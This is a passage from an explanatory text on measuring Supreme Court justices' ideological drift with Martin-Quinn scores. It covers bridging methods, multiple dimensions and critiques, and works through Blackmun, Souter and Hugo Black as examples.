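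A justice's statement about an earlier case tells us far more about how to align the two periods' scales if the justice is near that case's cut point. Suppose the cut point for calling *Roe* wrong is 0.5 and β is 1. A justice at 3.5 calls *Roe* wrong with probability 0.999, and shifting all the 1990s positions one point left lowers that only to 0.977. For a justice at 1.0, the same shift lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.31. But Sandra Day O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter, the justices nearest the middle in *Casey*, kept *Roe*'s central holding largely out of respect for precedent and did not say how they would have voted in 1973.

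Logical relations between cases can also help separate a change in the justice from a change in the cases. Anyone who would let a state execute people for crimes they committed at fifteen should also accept it for crimes committed at seventeen, so the cut point for a case about fifteen-year-olds must lie to the right of the cut point for a case about seventeen-year-olds. *Stanford* and *Roper* involved almost the same question, so an analyst could require their cut points to be equal. Five justices voted in both. Rehnquist, O'Connor and Scalia allowed the executions each time, Stevens opposed them each time, and only Kennedy switched. The ordinary Martin-Quinn model treats the cases as unrelated, with separate cut points, so it doesn't use this information.

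Congress and the presidency provide further links because politicians vote and speak on the same disputes as the justices. Bailey (2013), in *Data Page (JOP 2013)*, gives a position for every justice, president, senator and representative in each year from 1951 to 2011. He also includes legal parameters for the justices, separate from their ideal points, and files of cut-point information and comments on court cases. *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021) draws on 84,115 votes by justices and 689,460 observations of members of Congress. The congressional votes cover judicial confirmations and subjects that dominate the Court's docket, such as civil rights, abortion and speech. They include 175 roll calls on legislation that was identical in the House and the Senate, which puts the two chambers on one scale.

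A bridged scale should differ most from an unbridged one where the docket changed fastest, and the early 1970s are an obvious candidate. In Martin and Quinn's 2002 results, the Court became "quite conservative" once Richard Nixon's four appointees had joined, the last two in January 1972. Within thirteen months, that Court struck down the country's death-penalty laws and decided *Roe*. These two rulings don't refute scores based on many more cases. But a Court can score as conservative because it rejects the boldest of a very bold set of liberal claims, and lawyers who had won often under Warren in the 1960s had good reason to bring such claims.

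Bridging has weaknesses of its own:

- People choose when to comment. A justice is more likely to revisit an old case in order to attack it than to say that it was about right, and politicians talk about the famous ones.
- A senator who condemns a ruling may be speaking to voters at no cost, while a justice's vote binds people. The two statements may not measure the same thing.
- The old case may no longer mean what it meant. In *Roper*, the legal test depended partly on how many states still executed young offenders, and the number had fallen since 1989. Kennedy could say that the facts had changed and his principle had not.
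- Congress rarely votes on the questions of procedure and statutory detail that fill much of the docket, so the bridges carry most of their weight on a handful of public controversies.
- Somebody has to decide which cases are logically related, and two lawyers may disagree.

Even so, a biased bridge can be better than none, because without one an analyst has to assume that the docket's average never changes. The analyst can also test a bridge by removing some of the comments and checking whether the trends remain.

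### More than one dimension

A shift shared by all the justices doesn't affect measures of how they move relative to one another. A change in the mix of subjects before the court can distort even these relative measures, because a justice's position among colleagues may differ between areas of law.

Suppose Justice Dunn's position is 1.0 in criminal cases and −0.5 in free-speech cases, while Justice Eads's is 0.2 in both. If the cases are about equally informative, a model with a single line will place each justice near the average of the two positions, weighted by the number of cases. Dunn's estimate is 0.4, to the right of Eads, with 60 criminal cases and 40 speech cases, but falls to −0.05, to the left of Eads, with 30 and 70. A shift shared by both justices would not affect a comparison between them, but here the comparison would wrongly show Dunn crossing from the right of Eads to the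 left, even though neither has changed views.

This problem seems to arise in practice. When analysts let positions vary by subject, they find that justices are considerably more liberal in some areas of law than in others, and that which justice is the median depends on the subject much more than a single scale suggests. A justice's average across all subjects may therefore be the wrong measure to use in a bargaining theory where the median justice controls the outcome.

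White may be a real example of a justice who seemed to drift because the mix of cases changed. Epstein and colleagues report that some analysts regard his rightward turns as illusory. In their view, he consistently supported individual rights against the states and consistently sided with the police, so his overall record would depend on how many cases of each kind came up. The argument about bolder claims did not explain his late-1980s turn, but a change in the mix of cases might. Separate estimates for criminal and other civil liberties cases would help to test this.

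The evidence for a single dimension is reasonable but narrow. Martin and Quinn reported that about 93% of cases from 1981 to 1985 fall on a single dimension, but only one justice joined the Court in those years, and drift happens over decades. In older studies, Glendon Schubert needed two main dimensions, political and economic liberalism, to explain the votes of the late 1940s to the early 1960s. David Rohde and Harold Spaeth found three for the Warren Court and the first terms under Burger: freedom, equality and attitudes to New Deal economic regulation. Martin and Quinn's fixed-position scores have a correlation of 0.77 with Schubert's political scale and 0.56 with his economic one, so they account for about 59% of the variation in the first and 31% in the second. A justice of that era could have moved a long way on economic questions with little effect on the overall score.

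Splitting the docket by subject makes the estimates less precise. Seventy contested cases divided among four areas leave about seventeen in each, and the standard error of a share based on seventeen votes is around 12 percentage points. The usual compromise is to give full weight to votes in similar cases and less weight to votes in less similar ones. Because this pools information across subjects, much as the random walk does across neighbouring terms, it also smooths away some real differences between subjects.

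### Two critiques of the scores

Lawyers raised objections as soon as the 2007 study began to circulate. SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up* presented one short paper, *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (Farnsworth 2007), as a reply to the study. Ward Farnsworth, then at Boston University's law school, paid special attention to drift, where the most serious limit is that the model never uses the content of a case. If a justice's early docket was full of modest claims and her later docket was full of extravagant ones, the scores leave out that change, which may explain the whole trend.

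Defenders of the model can answer that it estimates a separate cut point for each case, so it can handle changes that affect some justices more than others. On this view, a justice who moves away from eight colleagues over twenty terms has changed, whatever the cases were about. That answer works for Blackmun's separation from Burger, but not for a change that most of the Court shares, and it is weaker where the mix of subjects also changed.

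Kevin Quinn, one of the scores' two creators, has since co-written *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (Ho and Quinn 2010), which lists common abuses of the scores. These include extrapolating across time and treating the scores as cardinal numbers, whose distances have a fixed meaning. Equal changes in score can have very different effects on a justice's votes. The fall from 4.22 to 3.45 is as large as a fall from 0.5 to −0.27, but in a case with a cut point at 0 and a β of 1, the first would leave the justice nearly certain to vote conservatively, while the second would cut the probability of a conservative vote from 0.69 to 0.39.

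Ho and Quinn argue that a score can be an illuminating summary of how justices differ in their votes, even for a reader who rejects the spatial theory behind it. Their remedy is to add legally meaningful data, such as information about doctrine, to the same kind of model and to use the model alongside a close reading of the cases. They apply this approach to the Court's constitutional turn of 1937, among other episodes. They defend the method well, but they concede that a plot of Martin-Quinn scores cannot by itself settle an argument about drift over several decades.

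Two further criticisms concern what the scores are supposed to measure. Fischman and Law point out that scholars disagree about what "judicial ideology" means. Someone who defines it as a position in the politics of the day will say that Stevens became a liberal even if he never changed his mind, while someone who defines it as a set of answers to fixed questions will say so only if his answers changed. *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points* challenges the analogy with school tests. Examiners can repeat some questions, known as anchor items, from year to year to tell whether the class improved or the test got easier. The Supreme Court has no anchor items, and its justices help to choose the questions they answer.

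### A checklist for the analyst

1. Say what the justice is supposed to have moved away from. Colleagues, earlier answers to the same questions and the politics of the day are different baselines, and a justice can move against one while standing still on another.
2. Start with colleagues who served in both periods. If the justice's position changed relative to nearly all of them, a shared shift cannot be the explanation.
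3. Work out how much slippage would overturn the result. Divide the gap by the number of terms, as with the 0.027 for Rehnquist and Thomas, and ask whether the docket could plausibly have moved that fast.
4. Fit the model again with a separate average cut point for each term, and once more with one or two apparently steady justices held in place. Trust the trend more if it survives both.
5. Look for bridges, including the justice's own later remarks about old cases. Give most weight to questions on which the justice was close to the cut point.
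6. Estimate the trend within each large area of law, then combine the areas using the same weights in every period.
7. Compare the timing with appointments and landmark precedents. A leftward trend that begins just after new conservative colleagues arrive may belong to the docket.
8. Read the opinions in the cases that contribute most to the trend, particularly where the justice relied on precedent or faced a rewritten law.
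9. Report the result as a change in the probability of a vote in a named kind of case, not as a distance on the scale.

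## Two worked examples: Harry Blackmun and David Souter

Richard Nixon appointed Harry Blackmun in 1970, and George H. W. Bush appointed David Souter in 1990. Both presidents expected conservative votes, but both justices ended their careers in the Court's liberal wing. The evidence that Blackmun drifted is about as strong as such evidence gets, because his scores, his agreement with colleagues, his votes on repeated questions and his private papers all support it. Souter's drift is harder to establish. Epstein and colleagues call him "the new Blackmun", but he arrived with a much thinner record, so part of the surprise may be due to mistaken expectations.

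### Where Blackmun started

Blackmun was Nixon's third choice for the seat, after the Senate had turned down two others. He had been a federal appeals judge for more than ten years, so the administration had a long judicial record to examine. According to Greenhouse, William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer, reviewed it and found Blackmun professionally respectable and reliably conservative. Reporters soon called the new justice the "Minnesota Twin" of Chief Justice Warren Burger, his friend since childhood.

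Blackmun's early votes fitted the label. He dissented when the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and again when it struck down the country's death-penalty laws. His predicted first-term score, based on newspaper editorials written before his confirmation, was 1.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 2.33. His actual score was 1.86. The difference of 0.17 is small compared with the typical first-term error of about one point, so there is no sign that observers misjudged him.

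He may have started slightly further right than his first score of 1.86, since the model's prior and his later liberal votes both pulled that score to the left.

By his tenth term, Blackmun was significantly more liberal than in his first. The probability that he was more conservative in 1980 than at the start was 0.00 to two decimal places. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the shift, but a change in the Court or its cases could still explain it.

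### Burger's twin, then Brennan's ally

Joseph Kobylka's counts of closely divided cases show how far Blackmun's alliances shifted. Ruger reports the figures for Burger, and Greenhouse adds those for William Brennan, the Court's leading liberal. (Their labels for the periods differ by a year here and there.)

| Period | Agreed with Burger | Agreed with Brennan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–75 | 87.5% | 13% | 100.5% |
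| 1976–80 | 45.5% | 54.5% | 100% |
| 1981–85 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 103% |

The drop of 42 percentage points between the first two periods is far too large to be noise. Even with only fifty such cases in each period, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 points.

Brennan's column adds little evidence beyond Burger's. When Burger and Brennan vote on opposite sides, Blackmun has to agree with exactly one of them, so his rates of agreement with the two add up to 100%. The sums in the table are close to that, as we would expect if the two men almost always opposed each other in these cases.

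Agreement across all argued cases provides further evidence because it includes many cases in which Burger and Brennan voted together. By 1981 Blackmun was voting with the liberals Brennan and Thurgood Marshall almost 80% of the time. Ruger puts the figure for the late 1980s at over 95%.

The break with Burger looks smaller in the scores than in the agreement rates. Epstein and colleagues found that Blackmun generally remained closer to Burger than Rehnquist was, with Rehnquist equally close only in Burger's last two terms. This is consistent with the agreement rates, which depend on where the cut points fall as well as on the distance between justices. Closely divided cases have cut points near the middle of the Court, and Blackmun had moved across the middle, so even a moderate distance from Burger produced many disagreements. Burger and Rehnquist could be further apart and still agree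 in most of those cases because they were both on the right.

### Had the Court moved around him?

Blackmun gave different answers about whether he had changed. In 1983 he told a reporter he did not believe he was "any more liberal, as such, now than I was before". Later in life he often said the Court had changed around him. Yet at his confirmation hearing in 1970 he had told senators that judges are human and that he supposed their attitudes change. In a 1992 speech he said a justice's constitutional philosophy is probably not fully developed on arrival, and that he would be disappointed in one who did not grow.

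These statements don't flatly contradict each other. Someone can grow by learning more about the law without becoming more liberal, and may well describe his own change as learning. But the statements don't help us choose between the two explanations, so we need evidence that doesn't depend on Blackmun's memory.

Philippa Strum's *Conversations with Justice Harry A. Blackmun* (2000) gives Blackmun's account in enough detail to test. He thought the Court of the late 1970s had two justices on each wing and five in the centre, including himself. Sandra Day O'Connor's arrival in 1981 gave the conservatives a third vote and left four justices in the centre. Blackmun then saw his job as keeping the Court in balance, and by late 1993 he thought five of his colleagues were consistently conservative.

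Most of the change in Blackmun's voting came before 1981, which suggests that new conservative colleagues were not the reason for his liberal votes. His agreement with Burger fell by 55 points over the three periods, and 42 of those points, about three-quarters, came between the first period and the second, when O'Connor was still a judge in Arizona.

The Court's membership was also unusually stable in the 1970s. Lewis Powell and Rehnquist took their seats in January 1972, halfway through Blackmun's second term. The only change from then until the summer of 1981 came in 1975, when John Paul Stevens replaced William O. Douglas. Stevens was more conservative than Douglas, but Martin and Quinn's fixed-position estimates put both men to the left of the Court's centre, so the change should hardly have moved the median. Lawyers who choose cases with the median justice in mind would therefore have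 had little reason to bring different ones.

If the cases had changed for some other reason, such as bolder conservative claims, the change should have pushed Potter Stewart and Byron White, who were ideologically close to Blackmun, the same way. In the 2007 study, Stewart was stable and White moved right at the start of the Burger years. Burger became more liberal in the late 1970s, which should have narrowed the gap between him and Blackmun. The simplest explanation for the 1970s is that Blackmun moved.

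His own account fits the 1980s better. Appointments by Ronald Reagan and the first President Bush did push the Court to the right, and Ruger acknowledges this. But they cannot explain a separation from Burger that had largely happened already. (Blackmun also insisted that he had "always" been more liberal than Burger. That could be true, since a justice can start slightly to the left of a colleague and still move a long way further left.)

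### The same question twice: *Usery* and *Garcia*

Blackmun's clearest change of position in his career was on federalism. In *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), he joined the five-to-four majority that ruled Congress could not apply federal wage and hour rules to most state and local government employees. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), he wrote the majority opinion in the five-to-four decision that overruled *Usery*.

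Of the eight justices who voted in both cases, only Blackmun changed his position. Burger, Powell and Rehnquist sided with the states each time, while Brennan, White, Marshall and Stevens sided with Congress. O'Connor had replaced Stewart in the meantime, but she voted as he had, so it was Blackmun's change that reversed the result.

The pair is better evidence that Blackmun changed his mind than that he moved far to the left. In his separate opinion in *Usery* in 1976, he indicated that he might vote differently on other facts and worried about what the ruling would mean for environmental protection. The cut point was evidently close to his position, so a small movement was enough to change his vote.

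Blackmun also had a reason for switching that was not obviously ideological. *Usery* protected the states' "traditional governmental functions", and lower courts had spent nearly nine years reaching contradictory rulings on what those were. Blackmun wrote that he could find no principle separating the functions courts had protected from those they hadn't. He told Strum that judges should pay attention to how their doctrines work in practice. By this account, he applied the same standard in both cases but had since learned how *Usery* worked in practice. A voting model can't distinguish that from a change in politics, because it uses only the votes.

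### Bankruptcy and abortion funding

In *United States v. Kras* (1973), Robert Kras said he could not afford the $50 fee to file for bankruptcy. Blackmun wrote the opinion against him and pointed out that Kras could have paid in weekly instalments of less than the price of a movie ticket. Marshall replied in dissent that the desperately poor almost never go to the movies. More than a year later, Blackmun learned that Kras had paid in full about a month after losing, and he sent the news to the dissenters.

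Four years later, in *Beal v. Doe* and two related cases, the Court ruled that states did not have to pay for abortions that poor women could not afford. This time Blackmun dissented, writing that there was "another world 'out there'" that his colleagues either ignored or feared to recognise. Greenhouse compares the two opinions and asks whether the same man could have written both.

Stewart and Blackmun voted on opposite sides in both cases. Stewart dissented in *Kras*, on the side of the poor, and joined the majority against them in *Beal*. On a single left-right line, leaving aside random variation in their votes, Stewart must have been to Blackmun's left in the first case and to his right in the second. A change in the cases alone could not reverse their order. Since Stewart's scores were fairly steady, Blackmun is more likely to have moved than Stewart.

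The subject matter of this pair weakens the comparison. Blackmun had written *Roe v. Wade*, and in *Beal* he may have been defending the right to abortion more than the interests of the poor. Greenhouse thinks he probably would not have taken up the cause of poor women so passionately in any other setting. If abortion and poverty belong on separate ideological scales, the two justices could have switched relative positions without either changing his views. A better test would use other cases about court fees and welfare benefits that don't involve abortion.

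### From *Furman* to *Callins*

Blackmun's record on capital punishment runs from his second term to his last. He dissented in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), voting to keep the existing death-penalty laws. When the Court declined to review a Texas death sentence in *Callins v. Collins* (1994), he dissented again, writing that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death" because he had concluded that no death sentence could be constitutional.

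His votes between those dates show a trend, so the evidence that he changed does not rest on a single opinion at the end of his career. Ruger reports that in his first decade Blackmun sided with the prisoner in fewer than half of the Court's death-penalty cases, well below the rate at which prisoners won. In his second decade he became a reliable vote for prisoners in these cases, while the Court was becoming less sympathetic to them.

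Epstein and colleagues used the Martin-Quinn model to estimate when Blackmun's drift would have changed his votes in the two landmark cases. They found that he would probably have voted to strike down the *Furman* laws if the Court had heard the case in 1976. He would probably have voted against the rewritten laws that the Court upheld in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) if it had heard that case after 1985.

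The estimate for *Furman* is doubtful. In July 1976, three months before the 1976 term began, Blackmun voted in *Woodson v. North Carolina* to uphold even laws that made a death sentence mandatory for certain murders, and he gave his *Furman* dissent as his reason. He was still openly defending his old position on the death penalty when, by the model's estimate, he was about to abandon it. The model estimates a single position from votes on all subjects, and by the mid-1970s he seems to have moved further on other subjects than on the death penalty.

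Two other opinions show how Blackmun treated statistical evidence. As an appeals judge in 1968, he upheld a death sentence that an Arkansas court had given a black man for raping a white woman. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), he dissented when the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of a black man who had killed a white victim. Researchers had found that courts punished crimes against white victims more harshly, by a factor of about 3.5 in the first case and 4.3 in the second. In 1968 Blackmun refused to infer discrimination from what he called "broad theories of social and statistical injustice". Morton Horwitz, in his review of Greenhouse's book *Becoming Justice Blackmun*, calls the later dissent a sharp reversal.

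But Blackmun had moved from the appeals court to the Supreme Court between the two cases. He told Strum that he had felt no need to develop a constitutional philosophy on the appeals court, partly because constitutional questions were rarer there and because "Washington would straighten us out". A judge who expects a higher court to correct him may reasonably be slower to accept a new kind of proof. The comparison would be stronger if both votes came from the Supreme Court.

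### A preference that may never have changed

In his *Furman* dissent, Blackmun wrote of his "distaste, antipathy, and, indeed, abhorrence" for the death penalty and doubted that it served any useful purpose. He still voted to uphold it because he found nothing definite in the Constitution against it and thought judges should not substitute their own preferences for a legislature's.

Ruger concludes that Blackmun's personal view of the death penalty probably stayed the same for his whole career. His conception of his role changed, specifically his view of how far the law and his office stopped him from acting on that personal view. His revealed position on the death penalty moved far to the left even though, if Ruger is right, he wanted the same outcome in 1972 and 1994.

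Statements like the one in *Furman* call for some caution, because a justice loses nothing by writing that he dislikes a law he is upholding, and doing so may soften an unpopular vote or make him look principled. Ruger raises this problem himself but believes Blackmun, because the abhorrence Blackmun expressed in 1972 matches the tone of his opinions twenty years later, when he no longer had any reason to pretend. Earlier evidence also supports Blackmun's sincerity, as Horwitz describes him as personally opposed to capital punishment while he was upholding death sentences on the appeals court.

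Gregory Sisk, a law professor and hostile critic of Blackmun, accepts much the same facts. Sisk, who shares the anti-abortion movement's underlying view, argues in *The Willful Judging of Harry Blackmun* (2005) that Blackmun habitually turned his political preferences into constitutional law. He finds one possible exception in Blackmun's early votes to uphold the death penalty despite opposing it, and sees the later votes as Blackmun giving up the last of his restraint. Ruger rejects the idea that Blackmun simply went from applying law to practising politics. The two disagree about whether the change was good, but both describe Blackmun as disliking the death penalty from the start.

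A strict view of the judge's role may explain why Blackmun deferred to state legislatures on the death penalty in *Furman* in June 1972, but it did not stop him from overriding them on abortion in *Roe* seven months later. Sisk reports that Blackmun had opposed laws restricting abortion since his days as a practising lawyer, so his vote in *Roe* matched his preference. Perhaps he thought the Constitution offered more basis for protecting medical privacy than for barring executions. Or perhaps he never had one general view of the judge's role, in which case we should be careful about saying that it changed.

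Blackmun's own views on sex discrimination appear to have changed. During the 1973 term, the Court heard a challenge to schools that forced pregnant teachers to take unpaid leave. In a memo to himself, Blackmun compared these rules to an Army ban on beards, which treats some men differently from other men. He wrote "Not sex related" at the top. By 1986 he was defending abortion rights as a matter of a woman's dignity and autonomy, whereas *Roe* had focused on her doctor. Greenhouse traces much of this change to his experience of defending *Roe*.

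The memo is better evidence than the *Furman* confession because Blackmun was not trying to persuade anyone. It shows that he did not yet see the problem as sex discrimination, rather than that he saw it and felt powerless to act. Horwitz therefore seems right that Blackmun changed both his conception of a judge's role and his understanding of how the world worked. His overall score combines the first change, which matters most for the death penalty, with the second, which matters most for women's rights.

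### Souter's move across the middle

When Bush nominated Souter in July 1990, reporters called him the "stealth" nominee because little of his long career had concerned the national disputes that senators cared about. He had been New Hampshire's attorney general, a trial judge there, and then a member of the state's highest court for seven years. He had joined a federal appeals court only that spring.

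Conservatives vouched for him anyway. According to Epstein and colleagues, Newt Gingrich, a Republican leader in the House, said that virtually every conservative who knew Souter trusted him. John Willke of the National Right to Life Committee said that Souter seemed to be a judicial conservative, which was satisfactory "if that's true". Newspaper editors rated him more conservative than they had rated O'Connor or Anthony Kennedy.

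Souter's first scores were close to theirs and well to the right of Blackmun, Stevens and Marshall. He was also the justice most likely to be the Court's median in the 1990 and 1991 terms, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.34, though in each term the median was more likely than not to be someone else. The scores put him near the centre of the Court, but his exact position is uncertain.

Souter then moved left in nearly every term. By his tenth term he was significantly more liberal than in his first, and by the mid-2000s he was closer to Stevens, the Court's most liberal member, than to Kennedy. His drift was not a freshman effect, as Earl Warren's was.

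Ruger (2005) describes the same movement as slight, from the Court's centre-right to its centre-left. He may have judged it smaller because the published scores he used ended in about 2000. He adds that even a slight movement mattered because it crossed the Court's middle.

### The case that people misread him

Souter's Senate testimony in September 1990 contained several signs that he might not be a firm conservative. He said that the Constitution protects a right of privacy that its text does not mention. He accepted that this right covers married couples but would not say whether it covers abortion. He also spoke admiringly of Brennan, whose seat he was about to fill.

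Less than two years later, the Court decided *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which many conservatives regard as his betrayal. Souter, O'Connor and Kennedy wrote a joint opinion that kept the core of *Roe* but upheld most of Pennsylvania's restrictions on abortion, including a waiting period. In deciding not to overrule *Roe*, they considered whether it had proved unworkable, whether people had come to rely on it, whether later law had made it obsolete and whether the facts had changed.

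*Casey* is poor evidence of drift. Souter had never promised to overrule *Roe*, and his vote fits what he had told senators about privacy. The vote also came in the 1991 term, when he was the justice most likely to be the median. His supporters had guessed wrong about one important subject, but his overall scores at the time were about as conservative as O'Connor's and Kennedy's.

His position on religion also appeared early. In *Lee v. Weisman*, decided the same month as *Casey*, he joined a majority that barred official prayers at a public school graduation, and he wrote separately arguing for a strict separation of church and state. His supporters were again surprised on a subject where they had known little about his views.

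Tinsley Yarbrough's 2005 biography offers a broader version of this reading. Its subtitle calls Souter a "traditional Republican", and Yarbrough presents him as a cautious judge with a high regard for precedent, including liberal precedents he may have disagreed with. Such a judge would look conservative while his colleagues were expanding old rulings and liberal once they began to cut them back. David Strauss similarly argues that American politics moved right around Souter.

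In a speech at Harvard in May 2010, after he had retired, Souter argued that judges cannot decide hard constitutional cases by reading the text and adding up the facts. His main example was segregation. In 1896 the Court accepted separate railway cars for black passengers, and in 1954 it rejected separate schools. Souter pointed out that the earlier judges could remember slavery, and separate cars may have looked like progress by comparison. Judges in 1954 were no longer comparing segregation with slavery, and they saw that separation marked black children as inferior.

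If Souter judged this way throughout, his votes could change as he came to see different meanings in the same facts, even though his method stayed the same. But a speech given after nineteen years on the Court can't establish how he thought in 1990, because people often describe their past selves in light of what they believe now.

### The case that he moved

If people misread Souter, that would explain why his votes differed from their expectations from the start, but not why the gap kept growing. He began close to O'Connor and Kennedy and ended well to the left of both. O'Connor also moved left, and Kennedy's scores were flat from the early 1990s, so Souter did not end up to their left because they moved right.

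The Court's membership did not change between 1994 and 2005, which makes those years as useful for studying Souter as the 1970s are for studying Blackmun. If Souter really moved during that period, his place relative to the same eight colleagues would have changed. The published descriptions cover his whole career, so an analyst would need to check how much of his movement came after 1994.

Blackmun's early impression of Souter points the same way. In late 1993, he named the Court's conservative core for Strum and included Souter "with a question mark". He explained that Souter might vote conservatively but had his own reasons, and predicted that Souter would grow. Blackmun, a liberal, had sat with Souter for three terms and seen his vote in *Casey*, but still counted him as more conservative than not.

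Souter took different sides in two cases that raised closely related questions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), he joined a majority that barred Congress from ordering state legislatures to deal with radioactive waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), he dissented when the Court barred Congress from making local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Of the seven justices who voted in both cases, only Souter switched sides, from the states to Congress. The cases were not identical, however, and Souter thought the founders had expected state officials to help carry out federal law, even if Congress could not command state legislatures. He also wrote that he found the second case closer than he had expected.

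The other pair of cases concerns nude dancing. In *Barnes v. Glen Theatre* (1991), Souter voted to uphold a ban on it because clubs that offered it might encourage crime nearby, and he did not ask the state for proof. In *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), he wanted the city to produce evidence and acknowledged that he should have demanded it in 1991 too. Borrowing a line from Samuel Johnson, he blamed his earlier vote on ignorance. Of the six justices who sat in both cases, again only Souter changed sides.

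Anyone who looks for reversals in a career of nearly twenty years will find a few, so these examples cannot show how common reversals were. To count them fairly, a researcher would list every pair of closely related cases that Souter heard, without looking at his votes, and then check how often he switched and in which direction.

### Telling a forecasting error from drift

The gap between a justice's current score and the original forecast has two parts:

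current score − forecast = (first-term score − forecast) + (current score − first-term score)

The first bracket is the forecasting error, and the second is the justice's movement since joining the Court. In the table, three imaginary justices have the same forecast and the same final position.

| Justice | Forecast | First term | Tenth term | Forecasting error | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
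| Misread from the start | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Moved after arrival | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Some of each | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

A president would be equally disappointed in all three by the tenth term. Blackmun clearly belongs in the second row, because his forecasting error was only 0.17. Souter's overall scores are closer to the second row than the first, and Epstein and colleagues say that Bush and the editors were not wrong about him initially. But on abortion and religion, he looks closer to the first row.

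The model slightly blurs the distinction between drift and forecasting error, because later votes affect the first-term score. For example, if a justice moves left by 0.15 every term, with the usual evolution variance and a standard error of 0.32 for each term's votes alone, her first-term estimate will be about 0.09 too far left. A little of her drift will then look like a forecasting error. An analyst can avoid this by estimating Souter's early positions only from votes cast up to the 1991 term.

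A larger problem is that an overall forecast can be right by accident. If editors expected Souter to be conservative on both crime and abortion, and he turned out very conservative on crime and moderate on abortion, his first-term score could match the forecast even though they had misjudged both subjects. A later change in the mix of cases could then look like drift, so the comparison needs to cover each area of law separately.

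Souter's opinions on New Hampshire's supreme court could supply the missing baseline. An analyst could find state cases on searches, confessions and religion that resemble later federal ones, then ask readers who don't know who wrote the opinions to predict his votes in the federal cases. If they predicted his votes from 1990 and the 2000s equally well, that would suggest that people had misread him when he was appointed. If their predictions were accurate for his first terms and then steadily worsened, that would suggest he drifted. As with Blackmun's ruling of 1968, the analyst would have to allow for a lower court's duty to follow the Supreme Court.

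Souter's private papers might show whether he saw the same questions differently over time, as Blackmun's did when they opened to the public five years after his death. Souter died in May 2025, and his papers are to stay closed for fifty years after that. Until then, the best substitutes are the memos he sent to colleagues, some of which are already in the Blackmun and Stevens papers at the Library of Congress.

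## Testing a judge's claim to have kept the same principles

Harry Blackmun conceded that judges' attitudes change, but Hugo Black, who sat on the Court from 1937 to 1971, categorically denied that his constitutional philosophy had changed. His Martin-Quinn scores nevertheless moved well to the right. Both the denial and the scores could be accurate, because the scores summarise which side Black took in contested cases, while his denial was about his reasons. To test a claim like his, an analyst has to work out what kind of change could have moved the votes and then look for it in the opinions.

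### What can change behind a score

| What changed | Trace in the votes | Trace in the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcomes | Movement in one direction, strongest where the law leaves most room for choice | New sympathy for one side, with the same authorities now supporting the opposite result |
| Role conception | More or less deference to legislatures, whichever side their laws favour | Different statements about what judges may properly decide |
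| Interpretive method | Movement left in some subjects and right in others | Different authorities, such as history in place of a law's purpose |
| Beliefs about facts | A switch confined to cases that turn on the fact | New evidence, or an old assumption withdrawn |
| Precedents the judge must follow | A switch soon after a major ruling | Continued disagreement with the ruling, alongside a vote to apply it |

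John Roberts's votes on abortion clinics show the effect of precedent. In 2016 he voted with the conservative side, dissenting when the Court struck down a Texas law that required doctors who perform abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), he voted with the liberal side to strike down a nearly identical Louisiana law. He wrote that he still thought the 2016 decision was wrong but that the Court should follow it.

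A judge's view of the judicial role is easiest to see when it conflicts with what the judge wants. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), Sandra Day O'Connor would have shielded California's medical marijuana law from federal drug enforcement, though she wrote that she would not have voted for that law herself. Ruger points out that a justice who writes this way may also be hinting that colleagues on the other side voted their preferences. One such statement is weak evidence, but if a judge made similar statements often for ten years and then stopped, the change would be worth investigating.

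A judge can change how she interprets the Constitution without changing her overall ideological score. Suppose Justice Ford hears 50 criminal procedure cases and 50 cases about rights that the Constitution does not name. She takes the liberal side in 15 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 45% overall. She then decides to enforce the text strictly, which helps defendants and hurts people claiming unnamed rights. On a similar docket, she now takes the liberal side in 25 and 20 cases, which is still 45%. An analyst who tracked only her overall share would call her stable, even though her approach has changed.

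### Hugo Black's literal reading

Black's denial that he had changed concerned his years as a justice. His views had certainly changed before then. The New Republic's *Hugo Black*, a review of a biography, finds his earlier membership in the Ku Klux Klan hard to reconcile with his first opinions on the Court, which insisted on equal rights for black people.

The First Amendment says that Congress shall make "no law" abridging the freedom of speech, and Black took those words to allow no exceptions. Law & Liberty's *Hugo Black's Misreading of the First Amendment* explains that he relied on the debates over the Bill of Rights as well as on its text. He dissented in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. His score of −1.727 in the 1947 term was the furthest left on the Court. For every term after 1960, Epstein and colleagues put the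 probability that he had become more conservative close to 1.

Black's defenders reply that the cases changed. In the 1950s, the government mostly punished people for what they said, wrote or joined. In the 1960s, it also punished them for sitting in, marching and occupying buildings, and people began asking the Court to recognise rights that the Constitution does not mention. A literal reader would support the earlier kind of claim and often reject the newer kinds. Tinsley Yarbrough devoted part of a book to the charge that Black had abandoned his absolutism (Paris and McMahon, 2015, *Absolutism and Democracy*). The dispute was still going in 1986, when *The "New" Hugo Black & the Warren Court*, by Burton Atkins and Terry Sloope, reported a real decline.

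Hugo Black's dissent in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) supports those who say he kept the same principles. The Court struck down a state ban on using contraceptives because it violated a right of privacy. Black wrote that he found the law as offensive as his colleagues did, but that no provision of the Constitution protected privacy in general. He had made the same objection to unwritten rights in his dissent in *Adamson v. California* (1947), where he wanted to apply the whole Bill of Rights to the states and rejected any looser standard of fairness. His position in *Adamson* put him on the Court's left because it would have helped a criminal defendant, but the same principle put him on the Court's right in *Griswold*.

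Poll taxes provide an even better comparison, because the legal question was the same both times. A few weeks after Black joined the Court, he joined its unanimous decision in *Breedlove v. Suttles* (1937) that Georgia could make people pay a tax before they voted. When the Court overruled that decision in *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), Black dissented, holding to his position of twenty-nine years earlier. The Martin-Quinn model leaves out unanimous cases, so his 1937 vote had no effect on his score, but his identical vote in 1966 counted as conservative and moved his score to the right.

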